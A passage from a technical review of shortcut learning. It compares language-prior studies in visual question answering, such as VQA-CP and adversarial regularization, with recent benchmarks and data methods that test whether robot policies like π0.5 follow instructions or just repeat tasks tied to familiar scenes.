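Fang and colleagues did this on a small scale with a physical robot arm. In each scene they recorded 20 demonstrations of one task and zero, one or two of each neglected task, then fine-tuned π0.5 on these demonstrations. In one scene, the 20 demonstrations used the middle one of three identical cups, and the neglected tasks used the left and right ones. In another, the 20 demonstrations showed the robot stacking a cup, and the neglected tasks were to put it on a plate or in a basket. The table gives the policy's successes in ten trials without counterfactual action guidance, the run-time correction that the same paper proposes.

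| Neglected task | No extra demonstration | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left cup | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Right cup | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Cup on plate | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Cup in basket | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Total of 40 | 3 | 8 | 22 |

Two demonstrations per task raised total successes from 3 to 22, a large gain from very little data. It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from better instruction following. Demonstrations of putting a cup in a basket also teach the robot the movement, and a robot that has never done it may fail even if it uses the instruction correctly. The left and right cups are a better test, because the robot has already practised grasping an identical cup between them. Successes with those cups rose only from 0 to 6 in 20 trials, compared with 3 to 16 for the plate and basket. With ten trials per task, the results for individual tasks are too noisy to support further conclusions.

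In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) worked on a larger scale in simulation. They took scenes from LIBERO, looked for every other task that the objects allowed, and kept the 59 that proved possible in the simulator. If a scene has $k$ tasks, a policy that ignores the instruction can succeed on at most $1/k$ of them. VQA v2 gives the same guarantee for questions, although Hou and Zhao don't refer to the research on bias in VQA.

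Hou and Zhao first tested π0.5 without further training. It succeeded in 93.8% of trials on 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the added ones, with 20 trials per task. Success on the added tasks depended heavily on which part of the instruction had changed. π0.5 succeeded in 29.3% of trials when the instruction named a different object, and in 11.0% when it specified the other of two identical bowls. When the destination changed, for example from the plate to the stove, it failed in all 260 trials. Hou and Zhao infer that the policy almost completely ignores descriptions of the destination. Success rates alone can't establish this, because they don't show whether the robot carried the bowl to the old plate or tried to reach the stove and failed.

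The breakdown by suite also shows a limit of balanced data. On tasks with a changed object, π0.5 succeeded in 33.8% of trials in LIBERO-Goal, where training had paired one scene with ten instructions, and in 37.7% in LIBERO-Object, where training had paired each scene with only one. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but training on ten instructions for the same scene doesn't seem to have made the policy better at following a new instruction.

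Hou and Zhao tested three other policies, which scored even lower on the added tasks, including 8.6% for π0. But their copy of π0 succeeded in only 48.3% of trials on the original tasks, about half the rate that Fang and colleagues measured for the official version. Because it failed so often on familiar tasks, its low score on the added ones doesn't show whether it ignores instructions.

They then fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations of some of the added tasks. The demonstrations came from scripted controllers, about 150 for each of 16 tasks, although the smaller runs used fewer. These are the success rates in percent.

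| Tasks in training | Tasks in test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 added | The same task | 3.75 | 90.0 |
| 5 added, 1 original | The 5 added | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| 5 added, 40 original | The 5 added | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 16 added | The 16 added | 26.2 | 6.2 |
| 16 added, 40 original | The 16 added | 26.2 | 27.5 |

π0.5 could reach the 90% in the first row without using language, because with a single task in training, the scene again identifies the task. Hou and Zhao attribute this result to memorisation. It does show that π0.5 can learn the movement, so the much lower scores in the other rows are unlikely to mean that the tasks are impossible.

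The drop from 28% to 4% is the most discouraging result, because the five added tasks were the same in both runs and only the original tasks had increased. Hou and Zhao call this dilution. A simpler cause, lack of practice, may also contribute. Both runs had 200,000 training steps, but the first had 300 demonstrations and the second about 2,000, so the policy saw each demonstration about a seventh as often in the second run. A longer second run would have shown whether the policy lacked practice or had returned to the shortcut.

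On all 59 added tasks, including the 43 that had no training demonstrations, the two largest runs scored 22.8% and 20.4%, compared with 21.4% before fine-tuning. Their scores on the original tasks fell from 93.8% to 89.5% and 85.5%. In VQA v2, nearly four in five questions had partners, whereas these runs added only 5 or 16 tasks to the 40 original ones, most of which still allowed the shortcut. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about what a fully balanced robot dataset would do.

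### What a robot pair costs

The second example in a VQA pair takes little work to collect because the photograph already exists. One person chooses it and ten people each type a short answer. The second example in a robot pair requires a movement, and usually someone has to steer the robot through it. Scripts like those of Hou and Zhao can generate the movement in a simulator, where the position of every object is known, but they are much harder to write for an ordinary kitchen.

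A table with five objects and three destinations gives $5 \times 3 = 15$ tasks if each instruction sends one object to one destination. At 20 demonstrations per task, covering them all takes 300 demonstrations, compared with 20 for a dataset that records only one task in the scene. Adding photographs to a visual question answering dataset doesn't multiply the work this way, because nobody has to learn or perform a task for each new photograph.

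The incentive to use the instruction is much cheaper than full coverage. With equal numbers of demonstrations, the uncertainty about the instruction at the start of an episode is $\log_2 15 \approx 3.9$ bits. Suppose instead that the operator records 20 demonstrations of one task and only two of each of the other 14. That makes 48 in total, and

$$H(\ell \mid v) = \tfrac{20}{48}\log_2\tfrac{48}{20} + 14 \cdot \tfrac{2}{48}\log_2 24 \approx 3.2 \text{ bits}.$$

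So 28 additional demonstrations provide most of the uncertainty that 280 would, but not the same skill. Fang and colleagues' robot still failed 18 of 40 trials with two demonstrations per neglected task.

An operator could also get the full 3.9 bits without recording anything extra, by rearranging the table before every demonstration and drawing the instruction at random. No scene would need to appear twice, since exact pairs are only one way to keep the scene from predicting the instruction. Data collection would be slower, because the operator could no longer repeat one task in one setting. Each task would also get fewer repetitions.

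### Generating the second movement

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, tried to obtain the missing movements from recordings that already existed. They mainly worked on navigation, where a wheeled robot follows instructions such as "Move along the wall on the left". Their method has three steps:

1. A program cuts each recorded route into pieces and labels them with short commands, such as "turn left" or "go forward", based on how the robot moved.
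2. At each boundary between pieces, a vision-language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) looks at the camera image and proposes something else the robot could have done there, with a matching short command. Where the robot turned right into a hallway, the alternative might be to turn left toward a door.
3. A small policy that understands only the short commands produces the corresponding movement, which becomes an alternative ending to the route.

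The small policy is less vulnerable to the scene shortcut. Its commands were derived from the movements, so "turn left" is always paired with a left turn, whatever the image shows.

Glossop and colleagues justify this with a lower bound on the conditional mutual information that Xu and colleagues bound from above. Let $c$ be the short command that describes an action. If the full instruction $\ell$ is related to $c$ only through the action, then

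$$I(a;\ell \mid v) \ge H(c \mid v) - H(c \mid v, \ell).$$

Several alternatives for the same image raise the first term, and a single matching command for each instruction keeps the second term low. At a junction with three equally common commands, each implied by its own instruction, the bound is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. Glossop and colleagues acknowledge that their method is connected to these quantities only heuristically. A wrong label can raise the bound as much as a right one, so the labels need a separate check. Eleven people judged 220 of the generated alternatives and found about 70% correct. A common fault was an ending that would probably have caused a collision.

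The navigation dataset contained 86,000 alternative movements. In 27 real-world tasks with five trials each, the policy trained with them succeeded in 68 of 135 trials, against 23 for the same policy trained without them. These totals, summed from the paper's results for individual tasks, differ by 33 percentage points, although the paper states 27. Most of the improvement came from tasks that involved going to an object (24 successes against 7, out of 45) or moving along something (27 against 2). On instructions about relative position, such as "Move to the left of the chair", the policy trained with the alternative movements succeeded 17 times, against 14 without them. Two prompts about a pillar narrowed this gap considerably, because the policy trained without the alternative movements succeeded in all ten of those trials and the other in only two.

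For a robot arm, Glossop and colleagues generated 500,000 alternatives from 60,000 recordings and tested six tasks, with and without other objects on the table. Without the other objects, the two policies performed about equally, with 35 and 32 successes in 60 trials each. With them, the individual results add up to 32 successes for the new policy and 19 for the standard one. (The paper prints the new policy's total as 35, and the 27-point gain it claims depends on that figure.) The shortcut explanation predicts this pattern, but one task, putting a mushroom in a pot, accounts for 8 of the 13 additional successes.

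CAST generates movements but no new camera images, so the training data show the robot beginning to turn left but never what it would see afterwards. The method also needs a simpler policy that can already carry out the alternatives. This requirement is easy to meet for driving, but for the arm, Glossop and colleagues had to use an existing policy that could follow commands like "move the corn to the plate". They, too, cite no work on language bias in VQA.

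### When a new label is enough

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, cite Goyal and colleagues as a precedent and set out what relabelling can and can't do. They make three changes to the training data, none of which requires another successful demonstration:

- They insert an extra object into the image from the camera on the robot's wrist, away from the path of the gripper. The recorded movement remains correct.
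- They replace some brief instructions with detailed ones. "Pick up the mug" becomes a description of which hand grasps which mug, where the mug is and where the hand takes hold of it.
- They cut up recordings of random motion and failed attempts, and label each usable piece with what the robot did in it. A failed attempt to pick up a bowl may contain a valid example of "move the empty gripper left and open it".

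The first change is the reverse of a balanced pair, because the image varies and the correct action stays the same. The third change is closer to a balanced pair, because it adds different movements with instructions that match them.

In the test, the policy had to put a named object into a named container, in 50 arrangements it hadn't seen. After ordinary fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 42% of cases, compared with 84% when all three changes were used. Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 demonstrations gave 48%. Each change alone gave between 52% and 56%, too close to 42% to distinguish reliably with 50 cases, but the difference between 42% and 84% is well beyond chance. Liu and colleagues also report that their method matched the 48% from 1,000 demonstrations with only 125. That count excludes the random and failed recordings, which also had to be collected.

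A separate set of trials better measures whether the instruction matters. The ordinary policy picked up an object near the wrist camera 68% of the time when the instruction didn't name it and 88% of the time when it did, a difference of only 20 points. After the three changes, the figures were 20% and 90%, a difference of 70 points.

For an offline test, Liu and colleagues edited 100 inputs in ways that either should or should not change the robot's movement. Their score is

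$$\text{GF} = \frac{2S(1-R)}{S + (1-R)},$$

where $S$ is the share of the required change that the policy makes and $R$ is the size of its response to edits that should have no effect. A policy that ignores the instruction has $S = 0$ for edits to the instruction, and so scores zero. On these edits, the ordinary policy scored 0.24, detailed instructions raised this to 0.47, and paraphrases of the original instructions only to 0.28. To know what the required change was, Liu and colleagues needed two expert recordings from the same starting state, one for the original input and one for the edited one. They avoided recording full balanced pairs for training but had to record them for the test.

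Relabelling can replace collecting new demonstrations when the recording already contains the movement that the new label describes. A long demonstration includes many shorter actions that nobody named, and a failed one may include several that worked. Editing the image can also work if the recorded movement is still correct for the edited version. But if every demonstration with a bowl shows the robot picking it up, changing the label to "push the bowl" makes the label false. Relabelling successful demonstrations also can't provide examples of recovery from a mistake, because the gripper closes and the arm lifts without the gripper ever having to reopen after a miss. Liu and colleagues note that someone has to record that movement before any label can describe it.

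## Tests in which the familiar correlation no longer holds

Balanced data makes a shortcut less useful, but a model can still gain from what remains of it on an ordinary test. The training and test questions of VQA v2 came from the same collection, so an answer that was common for a question type in training was also common in the test. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) measured how much a model could gain from this. A program that used only the first few words of a question, and gave the answer that most often followed them in training, scored 32% on VQA v2, and a question-only model scored 43%. A higher score therefore didn't show whether a new model recognised more in the image or had memorised the remaining priors more thoroughly.

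Agrawal and colleagues therefore built a test called VQA-CP, short for "Visual Question Answering under Changing Priors". They re-sorted the existing questions and photographs into new training and test sets, so that the common answers to each type of question differ between the two. VQA-CP v1 uses the original dataset, and VQA-CP v2 uses the balanced version.

### How VQA-CP re-sorts the questions

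The first step is to merge the training and validation parts of the dataset, since the answers to the official test questions aren't public. A program then groups questions that have the same opening words and the same answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go together if both answers are "white", but a question about a black dog goes into another group. Each group is placed entirely in either the training set or the test set, so no combination of opening words and answer occurs in both.

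The program then repeats two moves:

1. It takes the next group that has no place yet and puts it in the test set.
2. It lists the words in the openings and answers of the test groups that no training group contains yet. From the groups still without a place, it picks the one with the most of these words and puts it in the training set.

The procedure stops when the test set holds about a third of the data, and the remaining groups go to training. The second step keeps the test from becoming one of unknown words.

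Six invented questions are enough to show the effect.

| Group | Questions | Answer | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is there a dog? | Yes | Test |
| B | Is there a boat? Is there a train? | No | Training |
| C | Does the man have a hat? Does the cat have a collar? | Yes | Training |
| D | Does the bus have a driver? | No | Test |

Suppose the program first puts group A in the test set. The training set now lacks the words "is", "there", "a" and "yes". Group B contains three of them and group C only one, so B goes to training, leaving only "yes" missing. The program next puts group D in the test set, which adds "does" and "the" to the missing words. Group C contains all three missing words, so it goes to training. The test set now has two of the six questions, and the program stops.

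In this training set, the answer is always "no" after "Is there a" and always "yes" after "Does the". The test set reverses this pattern. A model that memorises which answer follows each opening gets all four training questions right and both test questions wrong. A model that checks the photograph for a dog can still answer the test questions correctly, because the training set included both openings and both answers.

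VQA-CP v2 has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. Excluding small words such as "is" and "the", 99% of the words in the test questions also occur in the training questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover 96% of the test answers. The training questions use about 121,000 photographs and the test questions about 98,000. The whole dataset has only 204,721 photographs, so some must appear in both sets. The test images are no more unusual than the training images. Only the answers that go with each type of question differ. For example, tennis is the most common sport in the training answers, and baseball is the most common in the test answers.

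### What happened to the scores

Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested each model on VQA v2, using its validation split as the test set, and separately on VQA-CP v2. The scores are accuracies in percent.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the opening words | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| Question and image, multiplied | 51.61 | 19.73 |
| Neural module network (NMN) | 51.62 | 27.47 |
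| Stacked attention network (SAN) | 52.02 | 24.96 |
| Multimodal compact bilinear pooling (MCB) | 59.71 | 36.33 |

The program in the first row scores almost 9% on VQA-CP v2, even though its answer is never the correct one there. This is because the ten people who answered each question sometimes disagreed, and the scoring gives credit for minority answers.

Every model lost at least 23 points. SAN, which uses the question to pick out the relevant regions of the image, lost 27.06 points, the same as the question-only model, so its lead over that model was 9.01 points on both tests. One would expect this if the new test removed the help from the prior and left the contribution of the image about the same.

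The yes/no scores suggest that the fall didn't happen only because the models had weak vision and needed the prior to make up for it. Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, yet SAN scored 38% and MCB 41%, so training must have pushed these models towards the wrong answer. On questions about numbers, all the models scored between 11% and 12%, no better than the program that uses only the opening words. MCB did much better on the remaining questions, about things such as colours and objects, where it fell only from 52% to 41%.

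The ranking of the models also changed. SAN scored slightly higher than NMN on VQA v2, but NMN scored 2.5 points higher on VQA-CP v2. NMN breaks a question into parts and assembles a network to match, for example from one module that finds dogs and another that counts them. The reversal suggests that an ordinary test can favour the model that depends more on priors. The gap is small, though. SAN's score ranged from 22.7% to 26.1% when Agrawal and colleagues re-drew the split with different random seeds, and they tested NMN on only one of these splits. The same reversal between the original dataset and VQA-CP v1 is better evidence. NMN's score still fell by 24 points despite its modular design, and Agrawal and colleagues suspect this is because it also contains a separate network that encodes the whole question.

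They proposed a model, GVQA, that separates two tasks. One part recognises objects and attributes in the image without access to the question's opening words. Another part uses the question to predict what kind of answer would fit, such as a colour. GVQA builds on SAN and beat it by about 6 points on VQA-CP v2, scoring 31.3%, but scored almost 4 points less than SAN on VQA v2. Nearly all of its gain came from yes/no questions, on which it scored 58%. For these questions, the re-sorting nearly reverses the prior, which later made some reported gains on VQA-CP hard to interpret.

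### New instructions in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF by keeping the scenes of LIBERO and changing what the robot should do in them. Each new instruction is feasible, but it is not the one demonstrated in that scene. The benchmark has 50 tasks in four suites:

- CF-Spatial has 15 tasks with objects that were only part of the background in training.
- CF-Object has 10 tasks that ask for a different object from the usual one.
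- CF-Long has 10 longer tasks with new targets.
- CF-OOD has 15 tasks with objects that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

Each policy went through 2,500 trials, 50 per task. Fang and colleagues recorded whether the robot followed the instruction and whether it did the old training task instead. The figures are percentages averaged over the four suites.

| Policy | Touched the named object | Completed the named task | Touched the training object | Completed the training task |
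|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |

The two touching rates can add up to more than 100%, because a robot can touch both objects in one trial.

The last column clearly demonstrates the scene shortcut. π0.5 completed the old task in 61% of trials, so it was often competently performing a task that the instruction hadn't named. Its 87% failure rate on the named task is weaker evidence, because a robot with poor motor skills could also fail that often.

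In CF-Object, where the instruction conflicts with the scene, OpenVLA-OFT completed the old task in 97.6% of trials, about as often as with no instruction, and touched the named item in only 2.0%. π0, by contrast, completed 26.8% of LIBERO-Object trials with no instruction but 45.0% of the old tasks in CF-Object. It touched the named item in just 6.0% of the CF-Object trials. So π0 needed some text to work properly in these scenes, but which item the text named made little difference.

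### Telling an ignored instruction from a missing skill

Hou and Zhao's success rates couldn't show whether π0.5 ignored a new destination or lacked the skill to reach it. The grounding rate helps because touching an object takes less skill than completing a task with it. π0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of trials and completed the named task in 13.2%, so in at least 17% of trials it reached the right object but failed later. The success rate alone would not distinguish these trials from ones in which it ignored the instruction. But the gripper can brush against an object by accident, and if only the destination changes, touching the object is no evidence that the robot is following the new instruction.

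Fang and colleagues also reran the CF-Spatial instructions after removing the object that the robot had learned to pick up in training. The named object and the required movement stayed the same, so extra skill can't explain any improvement.

| Policy | Touched the named object: before | After removal | Completed the named task: before | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8 | 31.9 | 1.1 | 14.4 |
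| π0 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 34.4 | 51.1 |
| π0.5 | 39.3 | 68.5 | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| Average | 39.0 | 64.4 | 20.0 | 40.0 |

The average success rate doubled, so π0.5 could evidently carry out many tasks that it had failed when the familiar object was present. Some of the increase may be due to chance, because a robot that reaches for objects at random is more likely to pick the right one when there are fewer. Removing an object that had no part in the training task would show how much chance contributed. With the familiar object gone, π0.5 still failed 46% of its trials, so missing skill or some other shortcut must account for many of the failures.

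On a physical robot, the shortcut also depended on what the instruction had to distinguish. In the scene with 20 Coke demonstrations and one each for Sprite and Fanta, π0.5 went for the named can in 19 of the 20 trials with the two rarer drinks, although it picked the can up in only 12. A policy that followed the frequencies in its training data would have gone for the Coke nearly every time. With three identical cups and the same numbers of demonstrations, the robot took the middle cup in 15 of the 20 trials in which it was told to take the left or right one. It picked up the middle cup successfully every time. Pretraining may have taught the model what a Sprite can looks like, whereas identical cups can be told apart only by position.

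Some tests change the order of the steps in the training task or leave some out. Fang and colleagues trained the robot to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When they asked for the banana first, it often began with the apple, and when they asked for only the apple, it frequently added the banana too.

### Swapping the viewpoint that went with each task

LIBERO-CF uses the correlations already present in LIBERO. A crossed-cue test introduces a correlation in training and then breaks it, which makes it the closest robot counterpart to VQA-CP. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained policies on two sets of LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations. In one set, the camera always filmed from viewpoint A and the robot always took objects from one group of positions. In the other, the camera filmed from viewpoint B and the objects were in different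 positions. They then tested the policies with the first group of positions filmed from viewpoint B and the second from viewpoint A. Every position, instruction and viewpoint had appeared in training, but not in these combinations.

Their explanation starts from how much the viewpoint $v$ reveals about the task $u$, relative to the uncertainty about each:

$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}.$$

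The second form holds for two sets of equal size that share no tasks or viewpoints, where $C$ is the sum of the task and viewpoint entropies within the two sets. With one task and one viewpoint in each set, $C$ is zero and the measure is 1, so the viewpoint fully determines the task. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each set, $C$ is 8 bits and the measure falls to 1/3.

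The viewpoint still reveals which set a demonstration came from, however varied each set is, and this always provides exactly 1 bit of information. Variety helps because that bit is no longer enough to identify the task. If each set has five tasks, the viewpoint narrows ten tasks down to five, and the policy has to get the remaining 2.3 bits from the instruction or the layout of the scene.

The experiments broadly support this. When Xing and colleagues widened the range of viewpoints within each set, or moved the two ranges closer together, the policies went from never succeeding on the crossed combinations to sometimes succeeding. Observers also scored how often each policy attempted the wrong task. This score began to fall while success was still at zero, so the policies started relying less on the shortcut before they could do the right task.

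Adding viewpoints did harm when they differed by task. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own, the success rate of one policy, MiniVLA, fell to zero on combinations that paired a task with another task's viewpoints.

Xing and colleagues repeated the test on a physical arm with π0, two cameras and two objects. The policy succeeded in 20% of crossed trials and attempted the wrong task in 60%. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. Success rose to 75% and the policy stopped attempting the wrong task, even though the training data still showed each of the original objects from only one viewpoint.

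### Why the same data misleads some policies more than others

In VQA-CP, all the models' scores fell by similar amounts. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, found much larger differences between robot policies. They used the crossed-viewpoint test on two tasks and counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper was nearer to the wrong bowl when it first closed. The table gives their results for the largest difference in viewpoint, as percentages averaged over three training runs.

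| Policy | Success, familiar combinations | Success, crossed combinations | Shortcut rate, crossed combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62 | 10 | 0 |
| SmolVLA with a randomly initialised action expert | 34 | 4 | 17 |
| SmolVLA with an older backbone | 37 | 4 | 45 |
| MiniVLA | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| π0 | 70 | 0 | 99 |
| π0.5 | 66 | 0 | 100 |

Success rates alone don't show how differently SmolVLA (10%) and π0 (0%) failed. π0 went to the wrong bowl almost every time. SmolVLA never did, and presumably had trouble reaching a bowl seen from an unusual angle.

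Gerigk and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters as well as the data. Of the SmolVLA versions they tested, the one with π0's PaliGemma backbone was the most prone to the shortcut. A version with Qwen2.5-VL also took the shortcut often, although Qwen2.5-VL was the strongest backbone on general vision-language benchmarks, so choosing a better vision-language model does not necessarily make the shortcut less likely.

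The evidence about the backbone is less clear than this suggests. The older backbone's shortcut rate of 45% has a standard deviation of 26 points across the three runs. The version with a randomly initialised action expert has a rate of 17%, with a standard deviation of 28 points, although the paper's text describes it as free of shortcut behaviour.

A second experiment points to the action expert instead. Gerigk and colleagues used another simulator, RoboTwin, where the robot had to put a block on the left or right mat, and the background colour was correlated with the side during training. When they crossed the colours, SmolVLA had a shortcut rate of 0%, while a version with the same backbone but a randomly initialised action expert had a rate of 100%. The action expert's earlier training on other robot tasks seems to explain the difference. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' claim in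 *APT* that the starting weights influence whether training ends at the vision-only solution.

On a physical robot, SmolVLA took no shortcuts when the colour of a cup was correlated with the side, but it took the shortcut in 27.5% of crossed trials when a blue towel in the background was also correlated with the side. That result comes from a single training run.

#### Measuring the shortcut without moving the robot

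Running a policy through hundreds of trials is slow, so Gerigk and colleagues looked inside the network for a sign of the shortcut. Their measure, the action margin, uses activations from the last layer of the part of the network that produces actions. They average these activations into one vector, $h$, for each combination of task and cue.

Suppose that training paired task A with viewpoint A and task B with viewpoint B. The policy now gets the instruction for task A with an image from viewpoint B. Let $c_{\text{task}}$ be the average activations for the trained combination with the same task, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ those for the trained combination with the same viewpoint. Then

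$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}} \rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert}.$$

The margin lies between −1 and 1. If $h$ is 3 units from the task average and 1 unit from the viewpoint average, and the averages are 4 units apart, the margin is $(3-1)/4 = 0.5$. A positive value means that the network is preparing to behave more as it did for that viewpoint in training, regardless of the instruction. The calculation needs only the first image of each demonstration, taken before the robot moves.

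Gerigk and colleagues compared the margin with the measured shortcut rate for seven policies at three sizes of viewpoint difference, giving 21 cases. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.83. If there were no ties, about 92% of all pairs of cases would be in the same order on both measures. The 21 cases are not independent, because they come from only seven policies, and a good ranking doesn't supply a threshold above which a policy is unsafe. The margin also requires someone to know which cue to cross, so it can test only for shortcuts that someone already suspects.

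They then used the margin to find where the shortcut arises, by blocking the action expert's access to the image or to the instruction in one layer at a time. In the three policies they examined this way, the image pushed the activations towards the familiar viewpoint in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction largely reversed this in later layers. In the policies more prone to the shortcut, the instruction's effect in those layers was weak or in the wrong direction. Their remedy, a training method called task scrubbing, therefore aims to make the image a less reliable guide to the task.

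### Other objects, random nouns and unrelated sentences

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction by naming a different object in the scene as the target, replacing object names with random nouns, or replacing the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence. They tested π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict future video frames.

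When the instruction named another object in a LIBERO-Object scene, π0.5 headed for that object in 13.0% of trials and for the original task's object in 86.5%. It completed the original task in 69.5% of trials, close to the 66.8% that Fang and colleagues found in CF-Object. The other three policies headed for the named object in less than 2% of trials. Learning to predict video evidently doesn't remove the shortcut.

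These trials offer another way to separate skill from instruction following. π0.5 completed the new task in 11.5% of all trials and in 88% of those in which it headed for the right object, so lack of skill explains very little of the failure in these scenes. On a physical robot, it completed the new task in only about half of the trials in which it chose correctly, so lack of skill also contributed to the failures there.

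In the tests with random nouns and unrelated sentences, Jiang and colleagues scored the robot on the original task, so a high score means that the policy didn't need the words they had removed. The table gives π0.5's success rates in percent, next to those that Fang and colleagues measured with an empty instruction. Both papers report the same scores for the usual instruction.

| Suite | Usual instruction | Random nouns | Unrelated sentence | Empty instruction |
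|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8 | 99.0 | 66.4 | 68.2 |
| Object | 98.2 | 96.6 | 64.9 | 56.6 |
| Goal | 98.0 | 81.5 | 11.7 | 10.2 |
| Long | 92.4 | 94.2 | 78.6 | 71.6 |

Replacing object names with random nouns seems to make almost no difference outside LIBERO-Goal, but the test is weaker than it looks because the program found those names with an incomplete list of 45 words. The list includes "basket" and "butter" but not "ketchup", "milk" or "soup". If the program followed the list exactly, it replaced "basket" in "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" but left "ketchup" unchanged. "Stove" is also missing, which may partly explain why π0.5 still scored 81.5% in LIBERO-Goal.

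An unrelated sentence had about the same effect as no instruction. Jiang and colleagues take the lower scores as evidence that the policies are sensitive to language, which is true in a sense. But, as with π0 and the empty instruction, a lack of information can't explain the drops in Spatial, Object and Long, so the unfamiliar text probably disturbs the network. Swapping the targets is the better test of meaning, and the policies mostly failed it.

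Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the activations of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 encode the named object. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations at the positions of the instruction's words. The probes identified the named object almost perfectly, even though the robot usually went for another one, so the network does not lose the name completely. This is not very surprising, since the activations come from the words themselves. The effect of fine-tuning on these activations is more informative. Before fine-tuning, π0.5 had similar activations for instructions that named the same object. Afterwards, its middle layers instead had similar activations for instructions given in the same scene. Jiang and colleagues present this as a description of the fault and don't claim to have found its cause.

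### Re-sorted data and repeated trials

VQA-CP changes both training and testing. Researchers have to train a model on its training set, because the VQA v2 training set contains many of VQA-CP's test questions. LIBERO-CF and the swapped targets of Jiang and colleagues change only the test, so researchers can apply them to a released policy without retraining it. The crossed-viewpoint tests are in between, because they control all of the fine-tuning data but not the million or so episodes that may have been used in pretraining. They measure how easily a policy picks up a new shortcut, whereas LIBERO-CF measures how much a released policy already depends on one.

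VQA-CP also takes far less work to run. People had already answered its 220,000 test questions, and a model needs to answer each only once. A robot test needs instructions that are feasible in the scene, a way to check each new goal, and a full trial for every result. These requirements limit Fang and colleagues to 50 tasks in simulation and ten trials per instruction on their physical robot.

The tests also differ in how much they change besides the correlation, which affects what a low score means. VQA-CP re-sorts the data but keeps nearly all test words and answers in the training set, so little else changes. The swapped targets in LIBERO-Object come close to this, because each object also appears in the training data. CF-OOD adds objects absent from the fine-tuning data, and there π0.5 touched the named object in 20.7% of trials. Some of those failures may come from not recognising the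 object, although the robot still completed the old task in 69.6% of trials. All of these tests keep the object where it was and change the words or the camera. The benchmark LIBERO-PRO moves the object to test whether a policy repeats a position or movement memorised in training.

The roboticists did not take these designs from VQA-CP. Neither Gerigk and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues cite the work on language priors, and Xing and colleagues developed their test from an analysis of robot datasets. None of them compare crossing viewpoints to re-sorting answers, though the two methods are similar.

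## Training methods that penalise reliance on one input

Testing on shifted data can reveal a shortcut but can't remove it, and new robot demonstrations are expensive. Researchers in both fields have therefore tried keeping the same data and changing the training so that a model benefits less from the input it over-relies on. Several methods run a single-input baseline, either question-only or vision-only, alongside the main model during training. Others use separate parts of the network for the two inputs.

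### An adversary that sees only the question

Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, attached a question-only model to an ordinary VQA model as its adversary. The VQA model has a question encoder $g$, an image encoder $h$ and a part $f$ that combines their outputs and chooses an answer. The adversary $f_Q$ is a small two-layer network that receives only the encoded question and learns to predict the answer from it. The full objective is

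$$\min_{f,g,h}\ \max_{f_Q}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{VQA}} - \lambda_Q \mathcal{L}_{Q} - \lambda_H\,\mathbb{E}\big[H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid I, Q)\big].$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VQA}}$ is the usual loss on the answers, $\mathcal{L}_Q$ is the adversary's loss, and $\lambda_Q$ and $\lambda_H$ scale the added terms. The adversary is trained to lower $\mathcal{L}_Q$ by improving its guess. Training normally passes the gradient of a loss back through the network and changes each weight to lower that loss. Here the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_Q$ changes sign when it reaches the question encoder, so the encoder changes in the direction that makes the guess worse. The usual loss still requires the encoded question to be useful in combination with the image.

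If $\lambda_Q$ is too large, the question encoder removes too much information. A model should still be able to tell from "What color" that the answer is a colour. The last term is meant to allow for this by rewarding a large difference between the adversary's uncertainty about the answer, $H(A \mid Q)$, and the full model's uncertainty given the image, $H(A \mid I, Q)$. A prior towards "blue" for the sky is then acceptable if the photograph makes the model more certain. The term looks like the conditional mutual information between answer and image, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that it isn't a proper estimate, because the two uncertainties come from different networks. They use it to update only the question encoder, because the main model could otherwise improve the score just by becoming overconfident.

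They tested the method on SAN, one of the models from the VQA-CP comparison, and on UpDn, a stronger model that represents a photograph as a set of detected regions. Scores are percentage accuracies, and "other" covers questions about things such as colours and objects.

| Model | VQA-CP v2, all | VQA-CP v2, yes/no | VQA-CP v2, other | VQA v2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 24.96 | 38.35 | 21.74 | 52.41 |
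| SAN with adversary | 27.24 | 54.50 | 16.33 | 52.18 |
| SAN with adversary and entropy term | 33.29 | 56.65 | 26.02 | 52.31 |
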